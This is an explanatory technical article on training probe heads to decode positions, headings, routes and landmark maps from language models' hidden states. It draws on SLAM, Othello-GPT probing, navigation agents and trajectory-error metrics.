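# Reading routes and maps from a language model's hidden states with a trained prediction head

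## Hidden states, heads, poses and maps

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. To compute these probabilities, it produces long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers can train a second, much smaller network to turn these numbers into statements about whatever the text describes. When the text describes someone walking through a place, the small network can output the walker's position, the direction they face, the route they took and the locations of landmarks. Robots have computed the same quantities from wheel sensors and cameras for decades. Researchers look for them inside language models because of a long-running argument about what such models learn from predicting text.

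### Hidden states and heads

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

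$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's computation. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it, so something that an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later. The vector that a model holds for one token after one layer is a hidden state. A model with 32 layers that processes a 500-token story produces 16,000 of them.

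The formula doesn't show how tokens influence one another. Part of $F_\ell$ is attention, which carries information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, never the reverse. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no answers about cause and effect, points out that the last token of a prompt has had access to every token before it, and that the model computes its next word from that token's final vector. In a story about a walk, the hidden state at the end of the fifth move can hold the position after five moves, and at most a guess about the sixth. Reading the whole route therefore requires a hidden state from every move.

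A head is a small network that someone trains, with known answers, to turn hidden states into a prediction. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{y} = W h + b$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. For a position on a plane, $\hat{y}$ has two numbers, and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared distance between $\hat{y}$ and the true position across many examples. The same form can also predict categories. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) fits one such head at every layer to find the depth at which the answer to a reasoning problem becomes readable.

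A frozen model's weights stay fixed while the head trains. The head's errors change only the head, so training it does not affect the hidden states. Researchers usually freeze the model when they want to study the model itself, and they then call the head a probe. In joint training, the head's errors also change the model's weights. This may give better coordinates, but it changes the model being studied. A good readout then shows that the model can learn to hold positions when trained to, but not whether it held them before joint training.

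### Poses, trajectories and the SLAM problem

The terms for what the head should output come from robotics. A pose is a position and an orientation, written as $(x, y, \text{angle})$ on a plane or as six numbers in three-dimensional space. A trajectory is the sequence of poses along a route. A landmark map gives the positions of named places or objects in one shared coordinate frame. Coordinates are world-centred if measured from a fixed origin, and agent-centred if measured from the agent's current pose.

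Suppose a traveller starts at a gate facing north, walks three steps, turns right, walks four steps and notices a well two steps to the left. With the gate as origin, $x$ pointing east and $y$ pointing north, the traveller is now at (4, 3) facing east, and the well is at (4, 5). The well's agent-centred position, two steps to the left, is given in the text, but a reader has to work out its world-centred position by adding up the moves and turns so far (dead reckoning) and then placing the well relative to the traveller's resulting position and heading.

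Estimating one's own trajectory and the map together, from motion and observations, is simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Applications in SLAM* (2024) traces the probabilistic version of the problem to a 1986 robotics conference in San Francisco, and Carlone, Kim and colleagues, in *SLAM Handbook*, credit Hugh Durrant-Whyte and John Leonard with coining the name in 1995. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, state the full problem in one line:

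$$p(x_{1:t}, m \mid z_{1:t}, u_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(x_1)\,p(m)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(z_i \mid x_i, m)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} p(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, u_i)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ stands for the poses up to step $t$, $m$ for the map, $u_i$ for the motion at step $i$ and $z_i$ for the observation made there. The left side is the probability of a whole route and map, given the robot's motions and observations. The right side splits this probability into simpler terms. Each $p(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, u_i)$ measures how well two successive poses fit the motion between them, each $p(z_i \mid x_i, m)$ measures how well an observation fits a pose and a map, and $p(x_1)$ and $p(m)$ express any prior knowledge of the first pose and the map. The split assumes that the map stays still, that the next pose depends only on the present pose and the latest motion, and that an observation depends only on the present pose and the map.

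The observation term depends on both the pose and the map, so neither can be solved for separately. A reader of the story who mistakes the right turn for a left one puts the traveller at (−4, 3) facing west and the well at (−4, 1), almost nine steps from its true position. The map can also correct the pose. If the traveller loses count of steps while wandering, then finds the well one step ahead while facing north, the traveller must be at (4, 4). Roboticists call recognising an earlier place a loop closure, and Gammelli and colleagues describe such constraints as crucial for correcting drift, the error that builds up along a route.

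Stories usually lack the sensor noise that makes SLAM hard for robots, so simple arithmetic gives the correct route and map. This makes a head's output easier to score but harder to interpret, because a large enough head could do the arithmetic itself from hidden states that record little more than the words.

### Mimicry or a model of the world

A network trained to predict text may not need coordinates. It might continue a travel story plausibly because such stories often follow patterns, such as people who leave at dawn coming home at dusk. Or it might track where the traveller is at each step. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a dispute between those who think that networks superficially mimic their training data and those who think that networks build models of the processes behind the data. They argue that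 accuracy alone cannot settle it, since a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet nobody would say that it contains a model of the game. People usually want to know whether good performance will carry over to new cases, and a table of memorised routes would not help on a street it doesn't include.

The dispute continues. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) calls it central to the field and lists evidence on both sides. Researchers have found representations of game boards and geographical coordinates inside transformers, but they have also found that models fail to track a state over many steps and break down under small structural changes.

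Part of the trouble is that "world model" has no settled meaning, and Li and colleagues offer a definition that an experimenter can test. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input data, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns the input into hidden states. The hidden states contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

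$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

to a good approximation. In the story of the gate and the well, $w$ is the true layout and the traveller's place in it, $\alpha(w)$ is the text, $g$ is the head, and $\varphi(w)$ is the true pose and the true landmark positions. The equation requires the head's output to match what one would get by looking at the world directly. The head has to be simple (linear, say) because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could compute the answer from any hidden states that preserve the input.

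Trivial cases can satisfy the equation, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function computes the same answer directly from the input. Navigation texts can easily fail this condition. If a story gives every move as a compass direction, the position is just steps east minus steps west and steps north minus steps south. That is a linear function of word counts, so a linear head that recovers it shows very little about the model. This shortcut fails when the story includes turns, because the effect of "three steps forward" then depends on every earlier turn. A world model is emergent if no simple function of the network's output yields it, which excludes a network trained to output coordinates, since it would have to represent them anyway. A world model is causal if its value predicts some aspect of the output. It may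 also be only local, holding for some inputs and not for others, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

The definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, which other researchers treat as central. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model as something that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models for understanding the present from models for predicting what follows. A head that outputs poses and landmarks is evidence about the narrower sense of a world model, which covers only the current state. A network could represent the traveller's present position without being able to compute where a proposed move would lead.

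### Decodable, organised as a map, used

People draw three different conclusions from a successful head, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a trained head can recover it from hidden states on data the head did not train on. The strength of this finding depends on the head. McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, studied FloWM, a network that predicts video of a room full of sliding blocks and keeps its memory as a grid of cells. They trained two heads to locate blocks that had left the camera's view. A linear head with 1,282 parameters, applied to one cell at a time, found 66% of them. A head with about seven million parameters and access to the whole grid found 89%. For blocks in view, the two heads scored almost the same, 95.7% and 96.5%. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the large head computes part of the hidden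 blocks' positions itself. The heads differ in both size and how much of the grid they cover, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

A stronger conclusion is that the hidden states organise this information as a map. In that case, all the places share one coordinate frame, the same readout works for each of them, and it gives the correct distance and direction between any two, even if the text never mentions them together. The hidden states could instead hold separate facts (the well is north-east of the gate, the mill is east of the well) that a capable head combines into coordinates. Every landmark's position would then be decodable even though the hidden states contained no map.

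The remaining conclusion is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it in the hidden state changes the model's output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role, and van Duijn and colleagues call this difference the causal gap. Li and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one part of a hidden state contains a perfect world model, but all later layers take their input from the other part. Every readout would succeed, yet nothing it recovered would affect the output. This is a practical worry with linear heads because a vector with thousands of entries has a great many directions, some of which may line up with a simple fact about the world by accident.

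The way to test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state is to edit the state and check the output. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that this worked on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, but still holds that structured representations do not settle whether a system understands anything in the human sense. A pose head can contribute little to answering that question.

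### From rats to navigation agents

Researchers first looked for internal maps in animals. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman argued in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" that a rat in a maze learns something like a map of it, in addition to a chain of responses to stimuli. Shortcuts became standard evidence, because an animal with a map can take a path it has never walked. In a 1973 experiment by Emil Menzel, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee cut across to the food instead of retracing the route. In 1978 John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel defined "cognitive map" more strictly, tying it to particular cells in the hippocampus and requiring that the animal can reach a goal from any starting point without being given that starting point. Researchers still disagree about whether ants and bees have maps.

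Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, ran a version of Menzel's experiment on neural networks. They trained agents in simulated copies of real houses to reach a point given as coordinates relative to the start. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by ten degrees, or stop. At each step it received its position and heading relative to the start but no information about its surroundings, so it could detect a wall only when a forward step didn't move it as expected. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory of fixed size (here 3,072 numbers) from one step to the next. The training rewarded agents for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and didn't involve maps.

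The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. Their path efficiency, a score that compares each path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%. They almost never succeeded without memory.

The researchers then copied an agent's memory at the goal into a second agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory, and placed it at the original starting point. Path efficiency rose from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second. The second agent cut out detours and crossed parts of the floor that the first had never touched, and the memory helped just as much on the way back from goal to start. The memory accounts for only part of the rise. Second agents that started with an empty memory also did better than the first agents, partly because the comparison drops the episodes in which the first agent failed. Compared with these empty-memory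 agents, the gain was 13 points, which is still large. A memory from an untrained network led along the same routes gave no gain over an empty one.

Wijmans and colleagues trained a head on the frozen agents' memories to draw a floor plan of the space within 2.5 metres of the path. In new houses, the drawn plans overlapped the true ones by 32.5% on average (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. Another head recovered where the agent had been 100 steps earlier to within about a metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received the memory of a different run. Neither result comes from copying the current input, as a readout of the agent's present position would have.

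The head supplied some of the floor plan itself. Houses have regular shapes, and where an agent had followed one wall, the head tended to draw a second wall parallel to it. The authors call the memory necessary but not sufficient for such predictions. They also conclude that the agents use their maps, but the evidence for this is less direct. The transplant shows that a second network can learn to use the memory, but it doesn't show that the first network used it to navigate.

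The result also did not extend cleanly to agents with a depth camera. On the overlap measure, an untrained network's memory gave slightly better plans than a trained one's (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained network did better on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that maps emerge only when the task offers no easier solution. If they are right, it is doubtful that a language model would form one. The agent without vision had to store everything it would later need in 3,072 numbers, whereas a transformer can use attention to read the hidden states of every earlier token, and so might answer a question about a route without ever building a map.

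## Choosing what the head must predict and how to score it

A head learns to output whatever its designer marks as correct, so before training the designer must choose a frame for positions, a numerical code for headings and a way to tell landmarks apart. In the best-studied case, changing only the frame turned a failed readout into a nearly perfect one.

A short route makes the choices concrete. A walker starts at (0, 0) facing north, goes forward 2 and sees a fountain 1 ahead. The walker turns right, goes forward 3 and sees a kiosk 2 to the left, then turns right again, goes forward 2 and sees a bench 1 ahead. With $x$ pointing east and $y$ pointing north, the answers are:

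| Stop | Position | Heading | Landmark seen there | Landmark's position | Fountain, as seen by the walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | north | none | | 3 ahead |
| 1 | (0, 2) | north | fountain, 1 ahead | (0, 3) | 1 ahead |
| 2 | (3, 2) | east | kiosk, 2 left | (3, 4) | 3 behind, 1 left |
| 3 | (3, 0) | south | bench, 1 ahead | (3, −1) | 3 behind, 3 right |

### World-centred or agent-centred positions

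The fountain stays at (0, 3) throughout, but its agent-centred position in the last column changes at every stop. The two are related by

$$r = R(\theta)^{\top}(l - p)$$

where $l$ is the landmark's world-centred position, $p$ is the walker's position, $\theta$ is the heading (measured anticlockwise from east), $R(\theta)$ is the matrix that rotates by that angle, and $r$ gives the distances ahead and to the left. Writing out the product gives terms such as $\cos\theta\,(l_x - p_x)$, in which the heading multiplies an offset. A linear head can add up the entries of a hidden state with fixed weights, but it can't multiply one entry by another. So a model could hold the fountain's position, the walker's position and the heading, all in linearly readable form, and a linear head trained to output "3 behind, 1 left" could still fail. The same holds in the other direction.

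The text gives each landmark's agent-centred position when it first mentions it, as with the well in the story of the gate, so a head that outputs "2 left" for the kiosk at stop 2 may only be copying. An agent-centred target tests more than copying once the walker has moved on. For example, the fountain's agent-centred position at the last stop (3 behind, 3 right) appears nowhere in the text. It makes sense to train heads for both frames and to score them at stops after the landmark's first mention.

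Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, compared the frames in recurrent networks that they trained to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid. They then trained linear heads on the networks' 512-number memories. The heads recovered positions relative to the starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, while heads for agent-centred coordinates stayed at chance. During training, the researchers had also penalised the networks for errors in reporting their own position relative to the start. When they dropped that penalty, the heads no longer beat chance, so the networks held world-centred positions because they were trained to, not because such networks do so naturally.

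### How the frame decided the result on Othello-GPT

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that was not told which frame to use. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips every line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of the mover's colour, so one move can change tiles far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of moves, such as "A4", without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of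 only 0.02% on the full range of games.

Li and colleagues then trained heads to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the frozen hidden states. Linear heads got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer. On an untrained copy of the network they got about 27% wrong, so training the network seemed to have added little. Heads with one extra layer cut the error to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network was still about 25%, so the extra layer alone could not compute the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

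Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed only the labels. They trained linear heads to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from at most 75% to 99.6%, slightly above that of the best non-linear head for black and white.

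The failure is easy to explain in hindsight. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then

$$c = m \cdot s$$

On black's turns the colour equals $m$, and on white's turns it equals $-m$. The direction in the hidden state that indicates a black disc on one move therefore indicates a white disc on the next, but a linear head has to use the same weights for both. If the head trains only on black's turns, "mine" and "black" become the same label and the problem disappears. A head with an extra layer can read ownership and turn from the network and multiply them to get the colour, which is probably how the original non-linear heads succeeded.

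The network also uses this information to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues added the head's direction for a changed tile to the hidden states, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors for the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Later work supports the relative frame. In *MetaOthello* (2026), the same labels worked for variants of the game with altered rules. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear heads could read the labels even from a one-layer network, although that network did not use them to choose its moves.

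Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the comparison on the original network and got 74.5% for black and white and 98.6% for mine and theirs. Garg also built a predictor that used who had placed each disc, and when, but ignored flips, and it scored about 80%. The linear black/white head scored lower than this predictor, so its 74.5% is no evidence that the network tracks flips.

For routes, the heading corresponds to $s$. If a linear head fails to find "the kiosk is at (3, 4)", that rules out only one encoding. The model may still encode the kiosk's position relative to the walker, the previous landmark or the last turn. Trying several frames of reference is therefore reasonable, but each one adds another chance of a lucky fit, so researchers should test the best-performing frame on stories that weren't used to choose it.

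### Absolute poses or changes between stops

At stop 2, the head could predict either the pose itself, (3, 2) facing east, or the change since stop 1. The walker faces north at stop 1, so the change is three steps to the right and a quarter turn to the right. This is almost exactly the story's instruction ("turn right, forward 3"), so a head can predict it from a hidden state that records little more than the last instruction. Adding up the predicted changes would then produce a good route, but the researcher's program would have done the dead reckoning rather than the language model. The absolute pose is a harder target and a better test because the hidden state at stop 2 has to reflect everything since the start.

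The choice between predicting changes and predicting absolute poses also affects how errors build up. Suppose each predicted change is off by 0.1 in a random direction. After 100 steps, the sum is typically off by about 1, because random errors partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every change is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the sum is off by 10. A head that predicts absolute poses doesn't accumulate errors this way, so if its error grows along the route, the hidden states probably record later positions less accurately.

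Some networks that reconstruct scenes from photographs combine the two. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *π³*, train a network to output a pose $\hat{T}_i$ for each image, but they score only the relative poses between pairs of images:

$$\hat{T}_{i\leftarrow j} = \hat{T}_i^{-1}\,\hat{T}_j$$

Shifting or rotating all the predicted poses together leaves every relative pose unchanged, so the network doesn't have to infer which coordinate frame the designer chose. Earlier networks treat one image as the origin, and Wang and colleagues show that the accuracy of these networks can fall sharply if that image is a poor choice. A pose head for text could train on the same kind of loss, but the loss would have to compare distant stops as well as neighbouring ones, or the target would again be little more than the last instruction.

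### Coding the heading

A heading measured as an angle jumps from 360° back to 0° at north, so a squared-error loss treats 359° and 1° as 358 degrees apart even though they are nearly the same direction. Suppose the head can recover from a hidden state only that the walker faces roughly north, and the true heading is 1° in half of such cases and 359° in the other half. The prediction that minimises the squared error is then 180°, which is due south.

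The standard remedy is to have the head output two numbers, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Nearby headings then always have nearby codes, and the average of the codes for 1° and 359° is (0.9998, 0), which points due north. More generally, *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) says that the map from rotations to codes should be continuous, because a jump in the code creates a jump in the training signal that is hard for networks to fit. The head needs both numbers because, as *SoK* (2021), a review of methods for estimating which way vehicles face, points out, the cosine or the sine alone does not determine the angle (90° and 270° have the same cosine).

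Borate, Shah and Vadali (2026), in *Where Am I?*, use this code in a head that locates a robot from a camera image, a laser scan and a labelled map. Their head takes one hidden state from a vision-language model and outputs four numbers, two for the position and two for the heading, and the two-argument arctangent turns the latter back into an angle. The loss is

$$12\,\|p - \hat{p}\|^2 + (1 - d\cdot\hat{d})$$

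plus a small term that keeps predictions away from the edge of the map. Here $p$ is the position, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and $d = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The factor of 12 is a choice about how much position matters compared with heading, and every pose head needs such a choice because distances and angles have different units. In this case the training also changed the vision-language model's weights.

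Under a squared-error loss, the length of the predicted vector is also informative. If a head can't distinguish north from south, its best output is close to (0, 0), but the arctangent still produces an angle from it. Reporting the lengths alongside the angles separates confident mistakes from guesses. When every turn in a story is a right angle, a head can also classify the heading as one of four directions. This avoids the jump, but the usual accuracy score counts a 90° mistake the same as a 180° one.

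The problem is worse in three dimensions. Zhou and colleagues prove that no code with four or fewer numbers is continuous for all 3D rotations, which rules out the common choices of three angles or a four-number quaternion. Five numbers are enough, but it is simpler to use six, the first two columns of the rotation matrix, which determine the third. In their simplest test, where a network only had to reproduce its input rotation, the discontinuous codes gave average errors up to 14 times as large as the continuous ones. A pose in space has six degrees of freedom, but a head that predicts one should output at least eight numbers, and usually nine, with three for the position and the rest for the rotation.

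### Landmarks by name or as a set

A head that predicts landmark positions needs an input specifying which landmark to locate. One option is to query by name. The head receives the hidden state together with the word "kiosk", or reads the hidden state at that word, and outputs one position. Scoring is simple because each prediction has one right answer. The weakness is that the head can learn to predict positions from names alone, for example if fountains tend to be near the starting point in the training stories. Each name should therefore appear equally often in all parts of the map.

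The other option is for the head to output all the landmarks at once, as a set with no fixed order. The scorer then has to decide which prediction goes with which landmark, and it normally chooses the pairing with the lowest total error:

$$\min_{\sigma}\sum_{k}\|\hat{l}_{\sigma(k)} - l_k\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all possible pairings. This asks more of the hidden state, because the head has to find out how many landmarks there are as well as where they lie. It also needs a rule for missing and surplus predictions, or a head could avoid errors by leaving out whatever it was unsure of.

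Matching predicted positions to true ones does not detect when two objects are swapped. If a head puts the fountain at (3, 4) and the kiosk at (0, 3) when the reverse is true, the best pairing gives an error of zero, while querying each object by name gives an error of 3.16 for both. To test whether the model represents where each object is, and not only which positions are occupied, the head has to output a name with each position, and the matching has to count a wrong name as an error.

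### What a shift or a rotation can hide

Without the words "at (0, 0) facing north", the story would still describe the same walk, but not its location or orientation. The route and map could be shifted and rotated together and still fit the text equally well. To fix the frame, the text must give an origin and a direction, or the researcher must adopt a convention such as "the start is the origin and the first heading is north". Gao, Chen and colleagues do the equivalent for a camera in *Map2SLAM* (2026) by holding the first pose fixed, which removes what engineers call gauge freedom. Photographs also leave the scale open, since a small room seen from nearby can look just like a large one seen from further away. Counted steps fix the scale in a story, but a phrase like "she walked for a while" leaves it open.

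Roboticists therefore align the predicted route with the true one before they measure the error. Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, write the result as

$$E = \min_{s,R,t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|p_i - (sR\,\hat{p}_i + t)\right\|^2}$$

where $p_i$ and $\hat{p}_i$ are the true and predicted positions, $t$ is a shift, $R$ a rotation and $s$ a change of scale. The minimum has an exact solution. One subtracts each route's average position, finds the best rotation by a standard matrix factorisation, computes the scale from the rotated route, and then finds the remaining shift. Setting $s=1$ keeps the scale fixed, as *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) does. Leaving out the alignment altogether gives the plain trajectory error.

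Two faulty heads show the difference. The first shifts every position in the example by (1, 1), so each stop is off by 1.41 and the trajectory error is 1.41. The second gets the first three positions right but misses the last turn and ends at (5, 2) instead of (3, 0). That stop is off by 2.83, which gives the same trajectory error of 1.41. After the best shift, the first head's error falls to 0 because its route was correct but in the wrong place, while the second head's error is still 1.22 because its route has a wrong turn.

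Alignment also reduces the error for the route with the wrong turn. The error falls from 1.22 to 1.03 if alignment can rotate the route as well as shift it, and to 0.79 if it can also rescale it. Four stops on a plane have only eight coordinates, and shift, rotation and scale together have four free parameters. With just two stops, the aligned error would always be zero. *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM* (2019) calls the procedure inherently problematic because it computes the alignment from the same estimate it is used to judge. This matters little for a camera path of several thousand frames, but many stories have only a handful of moves.

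A linear head often doesn't need alignment. If the model represents every route in the same transformed coordinates, say rotated by 30° and twice as large, training can find one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ that undo this for all stories. Aligning each story separately helps only if the coordinates vary between stories, and in that case the alignment uses the true answers to make corrections that the head would otherwise have to make. Reporting scores with and without alignment shows how much of the success depends on it.

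The route and the landmarks should share one alignment. If each had its own, a head that gets the route right but shifts every landmark by (1, 1) would score perfectly, even though it puts the fountain at (1, 4), off to one side of a walker who sees it straight ahead. The alignment should also exclude reflections. A head that confuses left and right throughout produces a mirrored map, which no shift or rotation can turn into the true one. The formula above allows only true rotations, so it detects this mistake, but a general-purpose fitting routine that permits reflections would report zero error.

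### What each error measure leaves out

Studies of language models usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\|p_i - \hat{p}_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|p_i - \bar{p}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average true position. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For example, *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) uses $R^2$ to score a linear head that reads $(x, y)$ coordinates on four-by-four grids, and finds that the coordinates become readable in the later layers.

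$R^2$ has no unit, so it doesn't show how far off the predictions are. If positions are spread evenly over a four-by-four grid, an $R^2$ of 0.9 means a typical error of about a third of a cell along each axis. On the 96-by-96 grid of the foraging networks, the same $R^2$ would mean an error of almost nine cells. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, report both $R^2$ and root-mean-square error for linear heads on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with separate tasks for relative position, orientation and absolute coordinates. On the English texts, absolute coordinates had a slightly higher $R^2$ than relative positions (0.40 against 0.37), but their root-mean-square error was about four times as large (2.80 against 0.71).

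A single $R^2$ for both coordinates can also hide differences between them. In the worked route, both heads with a trajectory error of 1.41 have a combined $R^2$ of 0.38, but their $R^2$ is 0.56 for $x$ and 0 for $y$. The route extends further east than north, so the same error lowers $R^2$ more for $y$.

$R^2$ also depends on how predictable the target is from the input. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and used heads to read a quantity that this calculation needs. When the data became noisier, the $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The network was recovering about as large a share of what was available as before, so the drop isn't evidence of a worse representation. Stories with vague distances would lower a pose head's $R^2$ in the same way. An $R^2$ of 0.6 may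 also be no better than what simple features of the text can predict, so interpreting it requires a baseline that sees only the input.

Trajectory error is in the units of the story, so it is easier to interpret, but it depends heavily on where along the route a mistake occurs. The next table adds two heads, one that misses the first turn but makes the second, and one that swaps left and right throughout. Step-to-step error is the root-mean-square error in the change of position from one stop to the next, measured from the walker's own pose. Landmark error is the root-mean-square distance between predicted and true landmarks, with no alignment.

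| Head | Trajectory error | After best shift | After best shift and rotation | Step-to-step error | Landmark error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts everything by (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Misses the last turn | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 2.45 |
| Misses the first turn | 3.32 | 2.45 | 1.03 | 2.45 | 4.55 |
| Swaps left and right | 4.24 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.16 | 4.90 |

A head that misses only the first turn has more than twice the plain trajectory error of one that misses only the last, because an early wrong turn displaces everything after it. If the alignment can rotate the predicted route, the two heads score the same. *A Photometrically Calibrated Benchmark For Monocular Visual Odometry* (2016) aligns the predicted path twice, once to the true start and once to the true end, and measures the distance between the two aligned copies, so the result depends less on where the drift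 happened.

Trajectory error also squares each distance, so a few large failures can dominate it. If one stop in a hundred is off by 100 and the others by 0.1, the error is 10.00. If the others' errors grow tenfold to 1, it rises only to 10.05. Lee and Civera propose a measure that uses medians instead of averages in the alignment and caps each stop's error, so that it still reflects how accurate the well-predicted stops are. A simpler precaution is to report the median distance beside the root-mean-square distance.

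A score can also look good because it leaves out the failures. *VOCA* (2026) evaluates ORB-SLAM3, a system that starts a new map whenever it loses track of the camera, only on the part of the route that its largest map covers. That may be the only practical way to score it, but the score then needs to come with the share of the route it covers. Similarly, if a head gives no position for some landmarks, its score needs to come with the share of landmarks it placed.

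Step-to-step error, which roboticists call relative pose error, shows when a mistake happened. For the head that misses the first turn, only the second move is wrong, because the third is correct relative to the walker's mistaken pose. *RAM-VO* (2021) describes this error as a measure of local consistency, usually taken over a single step. It does not detect the shifted head's error, and it understates slow drift, because a constant error of 0.1 per step is still measured as 0.1 after a hundred steps, when the position is off by 10. Trajectory error, by contrast, can hide jitter. Gao and colleagues show both problems in one camera-tracking network. It produces a path with severe local jitter when run continuously, and a smooth path that gradually bends away from the true route when run in short windows. For headings, the corresponding measure is the average angular difference, taken the short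 way round the circle.

Landmark error also reflects mistakes about the route. The head that misses the last turn puts the bench at (6, 2), which is 4.24 from its true position, and places the other two landmarks exactly. Its mean landmark error is 1.41, the same as for the head that shifts all three. Their root-mean-square errors differ, at 2.45 and 1.41, but neither average shows that the first head placed two landmarks exactly. With only a few landmarks, it is better to list each landmark's error.

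Exact-map accuracy, the strictest measure, is the share of stories in which the head puts every landmark in the right cell, or within some stated distance of its true position. All four faulty heads in the table score zero, although one places two of the three landmarks correctly and another has the right layout in the wrong place. Borate and colleagues report a similar measure for single poses, the share of predictions that fall in the correct grid cell. When they changed the lighting and textures of their test images, this share fell from 98% to 25%, while the average position error rose from 0.11 to 0.42 metres, still less than the width of a cell. The restyled test had only 16 images, but it shows how a moderate loss of precision can greatly reduce the share of exact matches.

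Exact-map accuracy is useful because a high average can hide how rarely the whole map is right. If a head places each landmark correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all of a ten-landmark map right only about 60% of the time. By the same arithmetic, 99.6% accuracy per tile on Othello-GPT would give a fully correct board in about 77% of positions. When Nanda and colleagues required all 64 tiles to be right, they found that late in the game the network often worked out its legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the heads could first read the whole board. Accuracy per tile would not have revealed this pattern, which they suspect arises because the network has simpler rules for nearly full boards.

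## Collecting hidden states and training the head

Training a head requires many hidden states paired with true poses. Human-written stories rarely include coordinates, so researchers usually write a simulator. It moves a walker around a map, records the walker's pose after every move and prints each move as a sentence. The resulting labels are exact and take almost no extra work to produce.

The map should change from story to story. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, every 120-step walk uses newly drawn two-letter names, such as "aq" and "px", for the places on its grid. Because no name has a fixed position, a network can locate "aq" only from the moves in that walk. The length and overall direction of the routes should vary too. If every walker heads steadily away from the gate, the number of sentences so far predicts the distance from it.

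### From stories to a table of numbers

The researcher runs each story through the frozen model once and saves the hidden states at chosen tokens and layers. For poses, the chosen token is usually the last in each sentence, often the full stop, because it comes after the whole description of the move. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained heads to predict the dates of news headlines from the hidden states of Llama 2 models. They got better results from a full stop added after the headline than from the headline's last token. For place names, they used the last token of the name.

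The head's accuracy can depend on which token the hidden states are taken from. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B guided an agent through grids presented as text. A head trained to label the grid's cells labelled about 75% of them correctly from hidden states just before the model's written reasoning, and about 60% from hidden states just after it.

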